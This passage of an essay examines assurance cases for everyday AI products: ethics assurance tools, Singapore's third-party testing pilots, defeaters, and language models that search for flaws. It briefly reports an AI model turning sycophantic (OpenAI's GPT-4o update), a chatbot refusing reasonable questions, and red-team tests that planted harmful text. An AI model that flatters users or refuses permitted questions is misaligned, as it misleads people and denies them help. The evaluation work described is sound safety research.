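
### Arguments with little evidence

Jianlong Zhou and Fang Chen of the University of Technology Sydney chose software that shortlists job applicants as the case study for *E-LENS*, their web platform for ethics assurance cases. An ethics assurance case argues that a system meets stated ethical requirements, such as being fair or explaining its decisions. Shortlisting software is a ranking product, like a feed, but a mistake can make someone miss out on an interview.

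Zhou and Chen work through one principle, transparency, in detail. They list eight losses and eleven hazards. One hazard is that the system gives a wrong explanation of its output. They suggest four possible causes of this, including unsuitable data and a badly chosen explanation method, and derive four sample requirements. The system should display an explanation beside each decision and show how faithful the explanation is, meaning whether the factors it names drove the decision. The other two requirements are to test faithfulness on data that resemble real inputs and to document the method.

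The finished diagram covers only explainability, but it is meant to let a reader confirm that "all ethical hazards are mitigated". The sample requirements don't support that conclusion. A properly tested and documented system that displayed a wrong explanation with a low faithfulness score beside it would meet all four requirements, and the hazard would still be there.

For the shortlisting system itself, Zhou and Chen describe a procedure in which the supplier answers questions about matters such as gender bias and privacy, and an ethics expert or regulator comments on each answer. A question turns green when the reviewer is satisfied and red when not, and the exchange continues until every question is green. The platform then produces a report. Zhou and Chen give no measurements of bias and name neither an employer that used the system nor an outside reviewer, so the case study demonstrates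 the software more than it demonstrates that any ranking is safe.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes two argument patterns, which are reusable templates left incomplete by design. The institute's researchers helped write them after a series of events with stakeholders in 2022, for products that range from wellness apps to headbands that record brain activity. One pattern covers explainability and the other covers fairness, which it divides into bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The maker of a mood-tracking app would still have to decide what "non-exclusion" means for its own users and find evidence that the app achieves it.

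The patterns describe how a team has established fairness over the life of a project. They therefore allow claims about the team's efforts instead of the outcome, a kind of claim that Buhl and colleagues rule out for frontier systems. A company could show that it consulted widely and checked its data for bias, and still have an app that works badly for people whose first language isn't English.

The Alan Turing Institute built an open-source tool with the University of York to help teams fill in such templates. According to their *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, the tool takes users through a case step by step and lets them share finished cases and comment on other people's. *Fair by design* (2024) explains that anyone a system affects can use the tool, though it may mainly interest developers. Public comments could give a small company some free outside review, if someone competent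 comments.

Neither the patterns nor E-LENS does much to handle products that change every night. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating most of the case. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of the property, how it was measured, the result and the conditions. A cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint of a file, ties the record to one version of a dataset or model. When engineers combine parts, rules combine their records, and software blocks any release that breaks the company's policy. If one part changes, the software rechecks only the parts that depend on it.

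Zhao demonstrates this Composable Assurance Framework on a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. The chatbot starts with 8,000 documents whose factual accuracy is 0.95, and its makers add 2,000 from a less reliable source, with an accuracy of 0.80. The framework computes a weighted average:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

These figures are assumed, and the rule can also be challenged. It weights the two sources by their number of documents, but the accuracy users experience depends on the questions they ask. If half of the questions concern the new material, the relevant figure is 0.875. Another of Zhao's rules has a similar weakness. When two models that resist attack with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, the rule assigns the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a cautious estimate. But if the models fail on different inputs, both are right only 40 percent of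 the time, and the other 60 percent of answers could all be wrong if ties are settled badly. The arithmetic is automatic, but someone still has to argue that each rule suits the system, just as the video app's engineers had to justify their assumption of independence.

In the last part of the example, the chatbot is live and its rate of factual errors rises from 2 percent to 5 percent. The software alerts the engineers because the rate has passed the company's limit of 3 percent, and it restores the previous version because the rate has also passed 4 percent. Zhao suggests that the errors rose because users had moved on to topics that the documents cover poorly. If so, the software detected a real problem quickly, but restoring the previous version probably would not fix it.

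Zhao calls the example a proof of concept and acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is measurable and certain. For subjective matters, Zhao would add a signed review by a human expert, which the software could require. The figures did not come from a deployed chatbot, and there was no outside review.

### When the supplier has the evidence

All of these methods assume that somebody can supply evidence about each part of the product, but a company that bought a part may not be able to. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud studied a Norwegian marketplace for second-hand goods that had added a ready-made recommender to its site. The recommender suggests products based on users' browsing, past purchases and demographics.

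The three researchers, from the Norwegian institute SINTEF, used the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a voluntary checklist that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Its questions cover seven areas, such as robustness, privacy and fairness. An online tool turns the answers into a score for each area and a list of recommendations. Users don't have to state a claim about the product or explain how their answers support it, so the result is not an assurance case.

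The three researchers practised together on one area and then assessed the recommender separately. Two senior employees of the marketplace, one from management and one technical, completed a fourth assessment together. On transparency, one researcher's answers produced a score of zero, the other two researchers' answers produced scores of about 3, and the company's produced about 4. The scores were closest on technical robustness and safety, where all of them were low.

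None of them had the supplier's documentation on the model, its training data or tests for bias. The researchers didn't ask for it because they wanted to try the checklist under the conditions buyers usually face. The company couldn't provide the information either, because, its technical lead explained, "we have bought standard off-the-shelf products". The tool had no "don't know" option, so the assessors guessed.

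Tokas and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat the scores as measurements of trustworthiness. They argue that better documents would remove some of the disagreement, but not the part that comes from differences in values. Assessors would disagree about an assurance case for the same two reasons, but they could at least record a guess as an assumption, where a reviewer could find it and ask the supplier about it.

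The researchers found the discussions useful for raising concerns, but the company called the exercise "very little useful" for judging the recommender's quality or functionality. Some of the advice, such as installing a stop button, did not suit a shop. Tokas and colleagues think ALTAI works best for systems that a firm builds itself and that are critical enough for questions about safety and human oversight to be meaningful. This is a problem for the practice argument, which depends on people finding the exercise worthwhile for products where little can go wrong, although the evidence is only one company's opinion of one checklist.

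Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends assurance cases in its *Annexe 5* as a way to organise the records behind an AI system and as a reasonable way to manage purchases. This advice would help with the missing documents. A supplier would prepare its argument and evidence in advance and show them to potential customers. It could keep commercially sensitive evidence in a separate store that only certain auditors and overseers can open. The Norwegian marketplace could then have asked for a case about the recommender and built its own case about the marketplace on top of it.

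The annexe also gives a sample claim for a fairness case, that the outcome a model learns to predict doesn't reflect "underlying structural biases or discrimination". That claim would be hard to support for most recommenders, because a model trained on past clicks learns whatever prejudices those clicks reflect.

Suppliers do not have to follow this advice. The annexe is part of guidance that the regulator issued jointly with the Turing Institute, and the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes that guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, according to a notice on the ICO and Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The regulator still listed the guidance in the summer of 2026.

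Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions, which will have more legal weight. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later that year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). The ICO also consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions until 29 May, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). If the code includes assurance cases, suppliers will have a much stronger reason to write them.

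### Real tests with no argument on top

Singapore has the most evidence from real products. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, began matching companies that used generative AI with outside firms that would test it. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on 17 applications and 16 testing firms. Only five applications were for people outside the company, and most of the 17 had a human in the loop. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists ten conversational chatbots and eight applications that classified things or made recommendations, with some in both groups.

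The pilot's rules required a product that was already live or intended to go live, and a tester that had neither built nor deployed it. They limited the pilot to technical testing and excluded checks on whether a company had followed a process. The pilot therefore produced the evidence that *E-LENS* and Zhao lack, but participants did not have to state what level of risk was acceptable or argue that the tests showed the product met it.

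AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* describes a test of a public chatbot that gives driving advice on an insurer's website. The chatbot bases its answers on a public document of about 200 pages. The tester, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. It generated about 10,000 questions from the document, 100,000 on related topics that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attempts to make the chatbot misbehave. A language model graded most of the answers, and people checked its grading.

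Verify AI found that the chatbot often made things up, and that many of its apparent errors were refusals to answer reasonable questions. A safety case would have to treat these failures separately, because a driver can look elsewhere after a refusal but may act on a wrong answer. It would also begin with what bad advice might do to drivers, whereas the insurer worried mainly about damage to its reputation and considered a rise in insurance claims a negligible risk.

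Even with no serious failures in 10,000 answers, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 1 in 3,300, by the same arithmetic as for the kettle's cut-out. Showing that the invented chatbot met its limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 answers without a serious failure. A reviewer would also have to believe that questions a language model wrote from a document resemble the ones drivers ask.

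The pilot's successor, which began in July 2025, includes more consumer products. *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* covers a feature of JobStreet, a job site in the SEEK group. When a job seeker opens an advertisement, the feature explains how well it matches their profile and suggests how to stand out. The testing firm AIDX invented candidates in three industries, and SEEK paired them with real advertisements from April 2026.

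To test for bias, AIDX copied a candidate's profile and changed one thing, such as signs of the person's race or gender, or the prestige of a former employer. A language model scored how much JobStreet's output changed. Because rewording alone can change what a language model writes, AIDX also made ten reworded versions of each profile it chose for this test. It used about 5,000 profiles in total. A separate test with 100 candidates and 900 reworded profiles checked whether the feature made false claims about people or contradicted itself.

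This is the evidence about bias that the E-LENS case study needed. To turn it into an assurance case, SEEK would have to say how large a difference between two versions of a candidate is acceptable, and why. For race, the acceptable difference might be no more than rewording causes. Education is harder because some jobs require a degree. SEEK would also have to address the gaps in AIDX's testing, which didn't cover bias by age, marital status or disability. The testing also didn't cover the system that decides which candidates see the feature, and that system could be unfair even if every explanation is impartial.

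SEEK ran the tests in its own environment and sent AIDX the outputs. This protected its users' data, but a sceptical reviewer would want evidence that the test environment matched the live site.

The test showed that strict safety controls made the feature less helpful. When AIDX planted harmful text in a profile, the feature often carried on with the task and did nothing to steer the conversation away from the harmful content. This would count as a success in an assurance case that measured only harmful outputs.

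AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications in 14 sectors so far. Not all of them suit low-stakes practice. For example, *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes the test of MangaChat, which offers early emotional support to young people in Singapore.

### Who does the work and what it costs

The two Singapore tests are unusual in giving figures for the work involved:

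| | Road-safety chatbot | JobStreet's job matching |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's time | About 38 hours | 40 workdays |
| Company's time | About 8 hours | 4 workdays |
| Tester's largest task | Analysis, 20 hours | Preparing test data, 15 workdays |
| Other costs | Under £1,000 in fees for language models | Computing for both firms |

The JobStreet test took more than eight times as long, counting eight hours to a day. AIDX spent ten days understanding the product and the format of its inputs, and had to hide its test material inside the fields of a candidate's profile. The AI Verify Foundation's pilot had already found that ready-made test data seldom suited a particular application. AIDX expects later tests to be cheaper because a company can reuse the test environment and some of the data.

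Neither set of figures includes time to write an argument. No comparable figures are available for the argument-building methods, but the Turing Institute warns that a case may take significant time and needs many kinds of expertise from across a project team. It suggests that smaller or less risky projects could use a lighter version. An assurance case for an everyday product therefore costs more than testing the product, but how much more is unknown.

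The work also needs people who don't usually work together. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), which covers the test of a public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport, describes close collaboration among the airport's governance, IT and business teams and outside specialists as essential. Language models did much of the grading in the Singapore tests, but the tests still needed experts. In the JobStreet test, people had to check samples of both the invented candidates and the grades, because one badly written prompt could have spoiled thousands of results.

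Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) observe in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* that data scientists are usually responsible for the quality of a machine learning component but are seldom familiar with assurance case tools, which are mainly for safety engineers. Their solution, pyAC, puts the case into the Python notebooks that data scientists already use. A notebook can hold a claim, the code that tests it and the reasons the result supports it, so an assessor can rerun the code. They demonstrate pyAC on one small part of a case, a search for wrongly labelled pictures in a set of traffic signs. They don't report testing whether data scientists write better cases this way.

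The Turing Institute's platform has the same skills problem. In *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance*, planning notes from 2024, its developers admit that users still need a lot of expertise. Their questions for future research include what stops project teams from adopting the tool.

In both of the tests with figures, the outside firm did more than 80 percent of the work. This helps independence but weakens the argument that such tests give developers practice for frontier safety cases. SEEK's staff spent their four days setting up an environment and writing code to simulate users, which taught them little about arguing that a product is safe. AIDX, the testing firm, got most of the practice. In May 2026, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms like AIDX, which could ease the shortage of capable reviewers. However, the scheme recognises skill at testing, and a reviewer of safety cases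 must also judge whether the tests support the claim.

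## Defeaters and what they find

Reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, to judge whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claim. The practice argument's second premise is that this search finds real flaws. The theory behind the search is well developed, but the experiments are few and small, and mostly concern cars, air traffic control and a particle accelerator. For consumer products, the evidence is a worked example and one incident at OpenAI.

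### Three ways to attack an argument

The idea of a defeater comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who studied defeasible reasoning, which new information can overturn. Something looks red, so you conclude that it is red. If a friend who has handled it tells you that it is white, you have a reason to believe the opposite, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer supports your conclusion, though you still have no reason to think it isn't red. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater.

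*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses these two kinds and describes workshops in which engineers look for them. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein also include undermining defeaters, which discredit the evidence. They illustrate all three with someone who argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The kettle's safety case is open to the same attacks:

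| Defeater | What it challenges | Tweety | The kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | A customer got a shock from one |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The meter in the leakage test was broken |
| Undercutting | The link between evidence and claim | Tweety is too young to fly | The 50 test kettles were new, and insulation wears out |

Only the penguin example shows that the conclusion is false. Bats can fly, so the claim about Tweety may be true even though the argument for it has failed. A kettle tested with a broken meter may be safe, but its maker doesn't know that. A company that discovers a rebutting defeater has to change the product or the claim. With the other two kinds, it may only need better evidence or a better argument.

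Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, also look for doubts about a case's context. One such doubt applies to the invented video app's case, because tests on registered teenagers don't cover a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult.

### Confidence by elimination

Some engineers build an entire assurance case by eliminating doubts, a method called eliminative argumentation. They start from a claim, list the reasons to doubt it, and remove them one at a time with evidence or argument. The method goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues think a successful test adds confidence only when someone can say which doubt it removes.

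They express confidence as a count. If a team has listed *n* doubts and eliminated *i* of them, its confidence is *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*". Their example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs with no user errors. They raise six doubts:

- The reviewers may have looked at an old design.
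- The review process may have been deficient.
- The logs may be inaccurate.
- There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity.
- The people in the trials may have been unlike the real users.
- The conditions may have been unlike real use.

In the example, the team has eliminated the first four defeaters, so its confidence is 4|6. The remaining two are the residual doubt. They would also apply to the test of Singapore's road-safety chatbot, which used questions from a language model instead of from drivers.

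A score of 4|6 does not mean the claim is 67 percent likely to be true. The count treats all doubts alike, although a wrong design matters far more than a slightly unusual group of users. Goodenough and colleagues say the total is less interesting than the list of doubts still open, because someone can use that list to decide whether more work is worthwhile.

Practising engineers have adopted the method. Two of its originators wrote *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) with engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company.

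### What happens to a doubt in Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby prefer positive arguments but want people to challenge those arguments. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for a systematic search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how each defeater should be handled.

A doubt can begin as a note as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Someone must eventually investigate it and either dismiss it or sharpen it into a specific defeater with its own argument. If that argument succeeds, the team has to change the case and perhaps the system. If someone refutes it, the original case stands, and the team can keep the exchange as a commentary for later reviewers. The team may also accept a defeater as a residual risk, but must explain why the risk is tolerable, given how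 likely the problem is and how bad it would be.

Until one of these things happens, the challenged part of the case counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The case therefore remains open even if a team has resolved 19 of 20 doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to frontier AI and proposes a way to prioritize defeaters.

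The rule would have applied to OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, which is the kind of vague doubt that Bloomfield and colleagues want teams to record. OpenAI could not have closed an Assurance 2.0 case without investigating the remark or writing down why it was willing to launch anyway. The testers were right, so pursuing their doubt might well have exposed a real flaw in a consumer product. But this is one incident viewed in hindsight, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have similar feelings about models that turn out to be fine.

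Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate their method with an electrician who has installed a light. The claim is that the light is OK, and the argument for it is that the bulb, switch and wiring are all OK. One defeater is that these three checks are not enough, because any of the parts could work now and fail next week. The flaw is in the claim rather than the light, because the claim should have included how long the light would keep working.

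An engineer who prefers eliminative argumentation can attach the opposite claim, "the light is faulty", and refute every reason it could be true. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim an exact defeater because it is the exact negation of the claim it attacks. This approach risks a fallacy called denying the antecedent. A broken switch would make the light faulty, but it doesn't follow that a light with a good switch works. If the list of possible faults is incomplete, ruling out every fault on it doesn't prove that the light works.

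Even after a team has resolved all the defeaters, its members may not be completely sure of their judgments. Bloomfield and colleagues let them put a number on each doubt and, by default, add the numbers up. If the team is 98 percent confident in each of the video app's five sub-claims, and fully confident in the reasoning that joins them, its doubt about the top claim is

5 × 0.02 = 0.10

so its confidence is 90 percent. Adding is cautious, since it gives the largest possible chance that at least one sub-claim is false. But the 98 percent is a matter of opinion. Burton and Herd make this criticism of numerical confidence scores in general, including Bacon-style counts. Bloomfield and colleagues don't use the total to accept or reject a case. They use it to decide which parts need more work.

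### Three attacks on the video app

The video app's top claim is that fewer than 1 teenage session in 100,000 contains five or more self-harm videos in a row. Suppose the company supports this claim by running its content classifier on the day's sessions each night, and for a month the classifier has detected no such runs.

A reviewer points out that the count would be zero even if the feed were full of such runs. The app uses the same classifier to limit teenagers to one flagged video in any ten. Any run that gets through must consist almost entirely of videos the classifier missed, and the count will miss them too. This is an undercutting defeater because the classifier did find no runs, but that result doesn't support the claim. The company can't refute the point, so it trains a separate classifier just for counting.

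The new count finds just under 1 bad session in 100,000, and the company thinks it has passed. Then people label a sample of videos by hand, and discover that the counting classifier catches only 60 percent of those about self-harm. This is an undermining defeater, because it shows that the evidence itself is wrong. Assume for simplicity that the classifier also catches 60 percent of the harmful sessions. The true rate is then about

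(1/100,000) ÷ 0.6 = 1/60,000

and the claim fails. An attack on the evidence has ended up showing that the claim is false.

That simple assumption is the most favourable one for the company. It holds if the classifier catches either every video in a run or none, as might happen with a new code word. If it misses videos independently, the chance that it recognises all five videos in a run is only 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. The true rate would then be about 1 in 7,800.

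The company now has to change the product, because better evidence won't be enough to support the claim. It lowers the chance that one self-harm video follows another from 30 percent to 10 percent. A run of five needs four such steps, so the rate of these runs falls by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, to about 1 in 4.9 million on the favourable assumption and 1 in 630,000 on the other. The claim holds under both assumptions. The company also starts correcting its nightly count for the videos that the classifier misses.

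A charity then publishes a test of the new version. It ran 50,000 sessions on accounts registered to 14-year-olds, and four of them contained a run of five or more, which is 8 in 100,000. If that is the rate for teenagers in general, the claim is false, so this is a rebutting defeater. The company attacks it in turn. The charity's accounts watched every self-harm video to the end, and only 2 percent of real teenage sessions look like that. Those sessions would contribute

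0.02 × 8/100,000 = 1/625,000

to the overall rate. This is almost exactly the company's more pessimistic estimate for all teenagers, so the charity's result is compatible with the claim.

The company has refuted the defeater, but the calculation also suggests that nearly all the bad sessions happen to the 2 percent who linger on such videos. The charity could fairly reply that those are the teenagers it is worried about. The top claim doesn't ensure their safety, so the company needs a separate claim that covers them.

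The remaining doubt is that both classifiers may miss a new code word until staff notice it, which can take a month. In the company's records, past code words at most tripled the rate. Three times 1 in 630,000 is 1 in 210,000, still below the limit, so the company accepts this as a residual risk and writes down the reason. Its Baconian confidence is 3|4.

The attacks changed the evidence, the product and probably the set of claims. But an invented example can't show how often real reviewers would notice such flaws, since whoever invents the flaws also decides that someone finds them.

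### Keeping a record

Someone who joins the company a year later may wonder why the ranking model avoids repetition so strictly, and relax the setting to gain watch time. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, argue that teams lose this kind of knowledge because they document defeaters poorly. They reviewed 46 papers, including some from neighbouring fields such as AI auditing, and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. For example, it should give the expertise of the people who raised the defeater, the reasons for dismissing it if the team did so, and any risk that remains. Their card organises this information under six questions. The company's card for the counting classifier might look like this:

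| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The nightly count is too low, because its classifier catches only 60 percent of self-harm videos |
| Why? | The true rate is at least 1 in 60,000, so the top claim fails |
| Who? | Two data scientists and a content moderator |
| When? | Found a month after counting began; check again every month |
| Where? | Main feed, users aged 13 to 17 |
| How? | Cut repetition to 10 percent and correct the count; new code words remain a risk |

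Gohar and colleagues present two case studies, a circuit made of DNA and a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. One assumption in the drone's safety case was that several sensors would back each other up. According to the card, combining the signals of badly calibrated sensors can make their errors worse. The card lists glare and partial cloud as triggers, but the proposed fix, keeping the camera from pointing too near the sun, doesn't obviously address cloud. Having the triggers and the fix on the same page helps a reader spot this gap, which is a small point in favour of the format.

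The project has also published 12 more cards covering seven systems. Gohar and colleagues report that reviewers could understand the cards people wrote, but they leave user studies to future work. They haven't measured whether people with cards find more flaws or waste less time than people without them.

### Asking a language model

Finding defeaters takes experienced people, and engineers may overlook the weaknesses in their own work. Several groups have therefore tried using language models. In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues tested the model on nine fragments of published cases. Eight concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator at CERN) from its own beam, and one concerned air traffic control. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the arguments without the 20 defeaters that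 engineers had already written for them, and asked it to supply its own.

The researchers tried four prompts, with and without a worked example and a description of the system. Software measured how closely the model's defeaters resembled the engineers'. Two people who knew the notation also rated them from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

| Prompt | Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | Similarity in meaning (−1 to 1) | Human rating (1 is best) |
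|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no description | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Description only | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Example and description | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The best prompt produced defeaters that the raters found moderately reasonable. Including a worked example improved the ratings, but adding a description of the system to a prompt that already had an example lowered them. These differences may not mean much, because there were only nine fragments and the raters agreed only moderately. The similarity scores have a more basic problem, because a model would lose points for finding a serious flaw that the engineers had missed.

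*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a more useful test, in which eight practitioners used a language model while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 percent of its defeaters to their cases. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters and found that about 52 percent gave concrete information on what was wrong, where, and why it mattered, while only about 5 percent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The practitioners found the tool especially useful for checking their work after their own first pass.

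This is the best evidence here that looking for defeaters changes real cases. It is indirect, because a practitioner may adopt a defeater out of caution, and the study didn't establish how many of the adopted defeaters pointed to flaws in the systems themselves.

Other researchers have asked models to do the whole review. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review published cases from healthcare, cars and computing against four criteria. The hardest criterion required the models to judge whether the premises were enough to support the conclusion and, if not, to look for defeaters. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

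All of these models are now well behind the best ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what a language model could find today. Better models would still be hard to score, though. Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. Eight of the works tested how well the idea worked. In one, a model looked for defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had written. But the examples in such studies were published before the models' training ended, so a model could have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small, academic ones that left out much of what a real aircraft safety case needs. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown that the methods work.

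### Nobody knows when the list is complete

Any search for defeaters can stop too soon. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, which proposed using language models for the search, acknowledges that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will find all the relevant defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues go further, saying that people can always think of more doubts. They admit that most newcomers find this disturbing, but reply that every safety case is open to revision anyway and that people always decide at some point that they have answered enough doubts. A written list of the doubts at least lets a reviewer see where the search stopped.

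Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, proposes that a team has done enough when it is so confident in its justification that it can't imagine any new information that would change its mind. Rushby presents this as a test of whether a belief is justified, since nobody could be certain the belief is true without knowing everything. But an unimaginative team can pass this test quickly, so it helps to have outside reviewers, who will imagine different things.

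It is also possible to estimate roughly how much a search has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Viger's study can be treated in a similar way. About 23 percent of the defeaters came only from people and about 30 percent only from the model. If both found the remaining 47 percent, then out of every 100 known defeaters people found 70 and the model found 77. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about

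70 × 77 ÷ 47 = 115

so about 15 would remain undiscovered for every 100 on the list. The real number is probably higher, because people and models tend to notice the same obvious problems, and neither may be able to think of the strangest ones. The calculation also counts every defeater equally, so it can't show whether the missing ones matter.

Experience in aviation suggests that missing claims could matter a lot. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to an earlier step, checking that the requirements address every hazard. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not properly addressed the possibility that a single sensor would fail. If consumer products are similar, a reviewer should spend less time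 on the classifier's test results and more on whether the case has the right claims. The company in the example could answer every doubt about runs of self-harm videos without ever considering that its feed keeps teenagers awake.

### Weak doubts can pad the list

A company that wants a good score can raise doubts it already knows how to answer. If the video app's team added 16 trivial doubts and refuted them all, its confidence would rise from 3|4 to 19|20, although the same single doubt would still be open. Gohar and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "defeater hacking", a term that also covers leaving out or misclassifying inconvenient doubts. They warn that it can turn the search for defeaters into a compliance exercise, much like the paper safety that critics complain of. Some published defeaters are empty even without any intent to mislead. Gohar and colleagues describe several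 as basically of the form "Unless it doesn't work."

Goodenough and colleagues advise ignoring the total and reading the open doubts. This removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't help if the company has left its worst doubt off the list. Gohar and colleagues suggest assessments by outsiders and automatic searches of failure records, both of which could turn up doubts that a company would prefer to omit. Their cards also have a field for severity, but the company would fill that in as well.

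Language models make it easy to pad a case with defeaters, even unintentionally. Viger argues that a false alarm from a model is tolerable because it makes engineers too cautious, whereas invented evidence would make them too confident. That is reasonable for a single doubt, but the practitioners in the study rejected about two defeaters for each one they adopted, and someone had to read them all. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a machine is a different task from doing the thinking, and that nobody knows how well people do the supervising. A team that has just answered 200 generated doubts may also become too confident in its case.

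Reviewers disagree about how much of this material they should see. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", so the finished case should contain only the argument that survived. Other reviewers want to check that the developers considered contrary views. The Assurance 2.0 software can show or hide the old defeaters to suit either preference.

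### What defeaters add to ordinary safety analysis

Graydon and Lehman raise a more fundamental objection. They accept that an argument can have weaknesses, but observe that many published defeaters are ways for a system to fail, such as a loss of power. Safety engineers already look for these failures in a hazard analysis. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces it, how much it adds, and at what cost.

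The 20 defeaters in the GPT-4 Turbo study support their complaint. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues classify 16 as rebutting, two as undermining and two as undercutting. Nearly all describe broken equipment or a signal that arrives late or not at all, and none gives a reason to doubt a test result. Even the two labelled undermining are about malfunctioning magnets. A competent failure mode and effects analysis of the accelerator should find most of them without any theory of defeaters.

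In partial reply, Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater to a hazard that threatens the argument instead of the system, and they expect some defeaters to reveal hazards that nobody had considered. The video app is an example. An analysis of the feed would probably not have revealed that the company was counting bad sessions with the same classifier that had let them through, because the count is not part of the feed. But a good statistician could have seen the problem without knowing what a defeater is. The search for defeaters has to do better than a careful reading of the evidence by someone qualified, and none of these studies compares the two or reports how many working hours the search took.

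Graydon and Lehman suggest a checklist as another alternative. If language models find defeaters by repeating common patterns, engineers could use a list of those patterns instead. This might suit consumer products particularly well, because their makers repeatedly face similar doubts. Engineers could use a one-page list to check whether the counting and the filtering share a classifier, whether the test users resemble the real ones, and whether the labels are still accurate. It would take little effort, but it would not help with a doubt that nobody had raised before.

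A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case with known flaws hidden in it. One group would search for defeaters, and the other would use a checklist and ordinary hazard analysis. Researchers would then compare how many flaws each group found per hour. Cases for everyday products would suit this test because they are less sensitive than cases for nuclear plants, and people who understand the products are easier to find. So far, the evidence supports only a weaker form of the second premise, that practitioners who look for defeaters find weaknesses they consider worth adding to their cases. Nobody has shown that they find more than they would by other means.

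## Required safety cases for ordinary software in England's health service

The practice argument's third premise is that firms will write assurance cases for everyday products and that reviewers can tell good ones from bad. Consumer companies have provided little evidence on either point. England's National Health Service (NHS) has provided more, because since 2009 its standards have called for safety cases for most of the software that staff use in patient care. The standards apply to patient records and prescribing systems as well as chatbots and AI note-taking tools. Most of this software probably isn't machine learning, and many of its users are clinicians, so the evidence it provides about ordinary consumer ML is indirect.

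### One product, two safety cases

The standard for makers is DCB0129, and the one for organisations that deploy a product is DCB0160. A maker writes one safety case, which it can give to every customer. Each customer then has to write its own about how it will use the product, so if 100 hospitals buy the same software, there should be 101 safety cases.

A hypothetical app might calculate drug doses from a patient's weight. The maker's safety case would have to cover a rounding error in the formula, while a hospital's would have to cover a ward whose scales show pounds when the app expects kilograms, which the maker could not know about.

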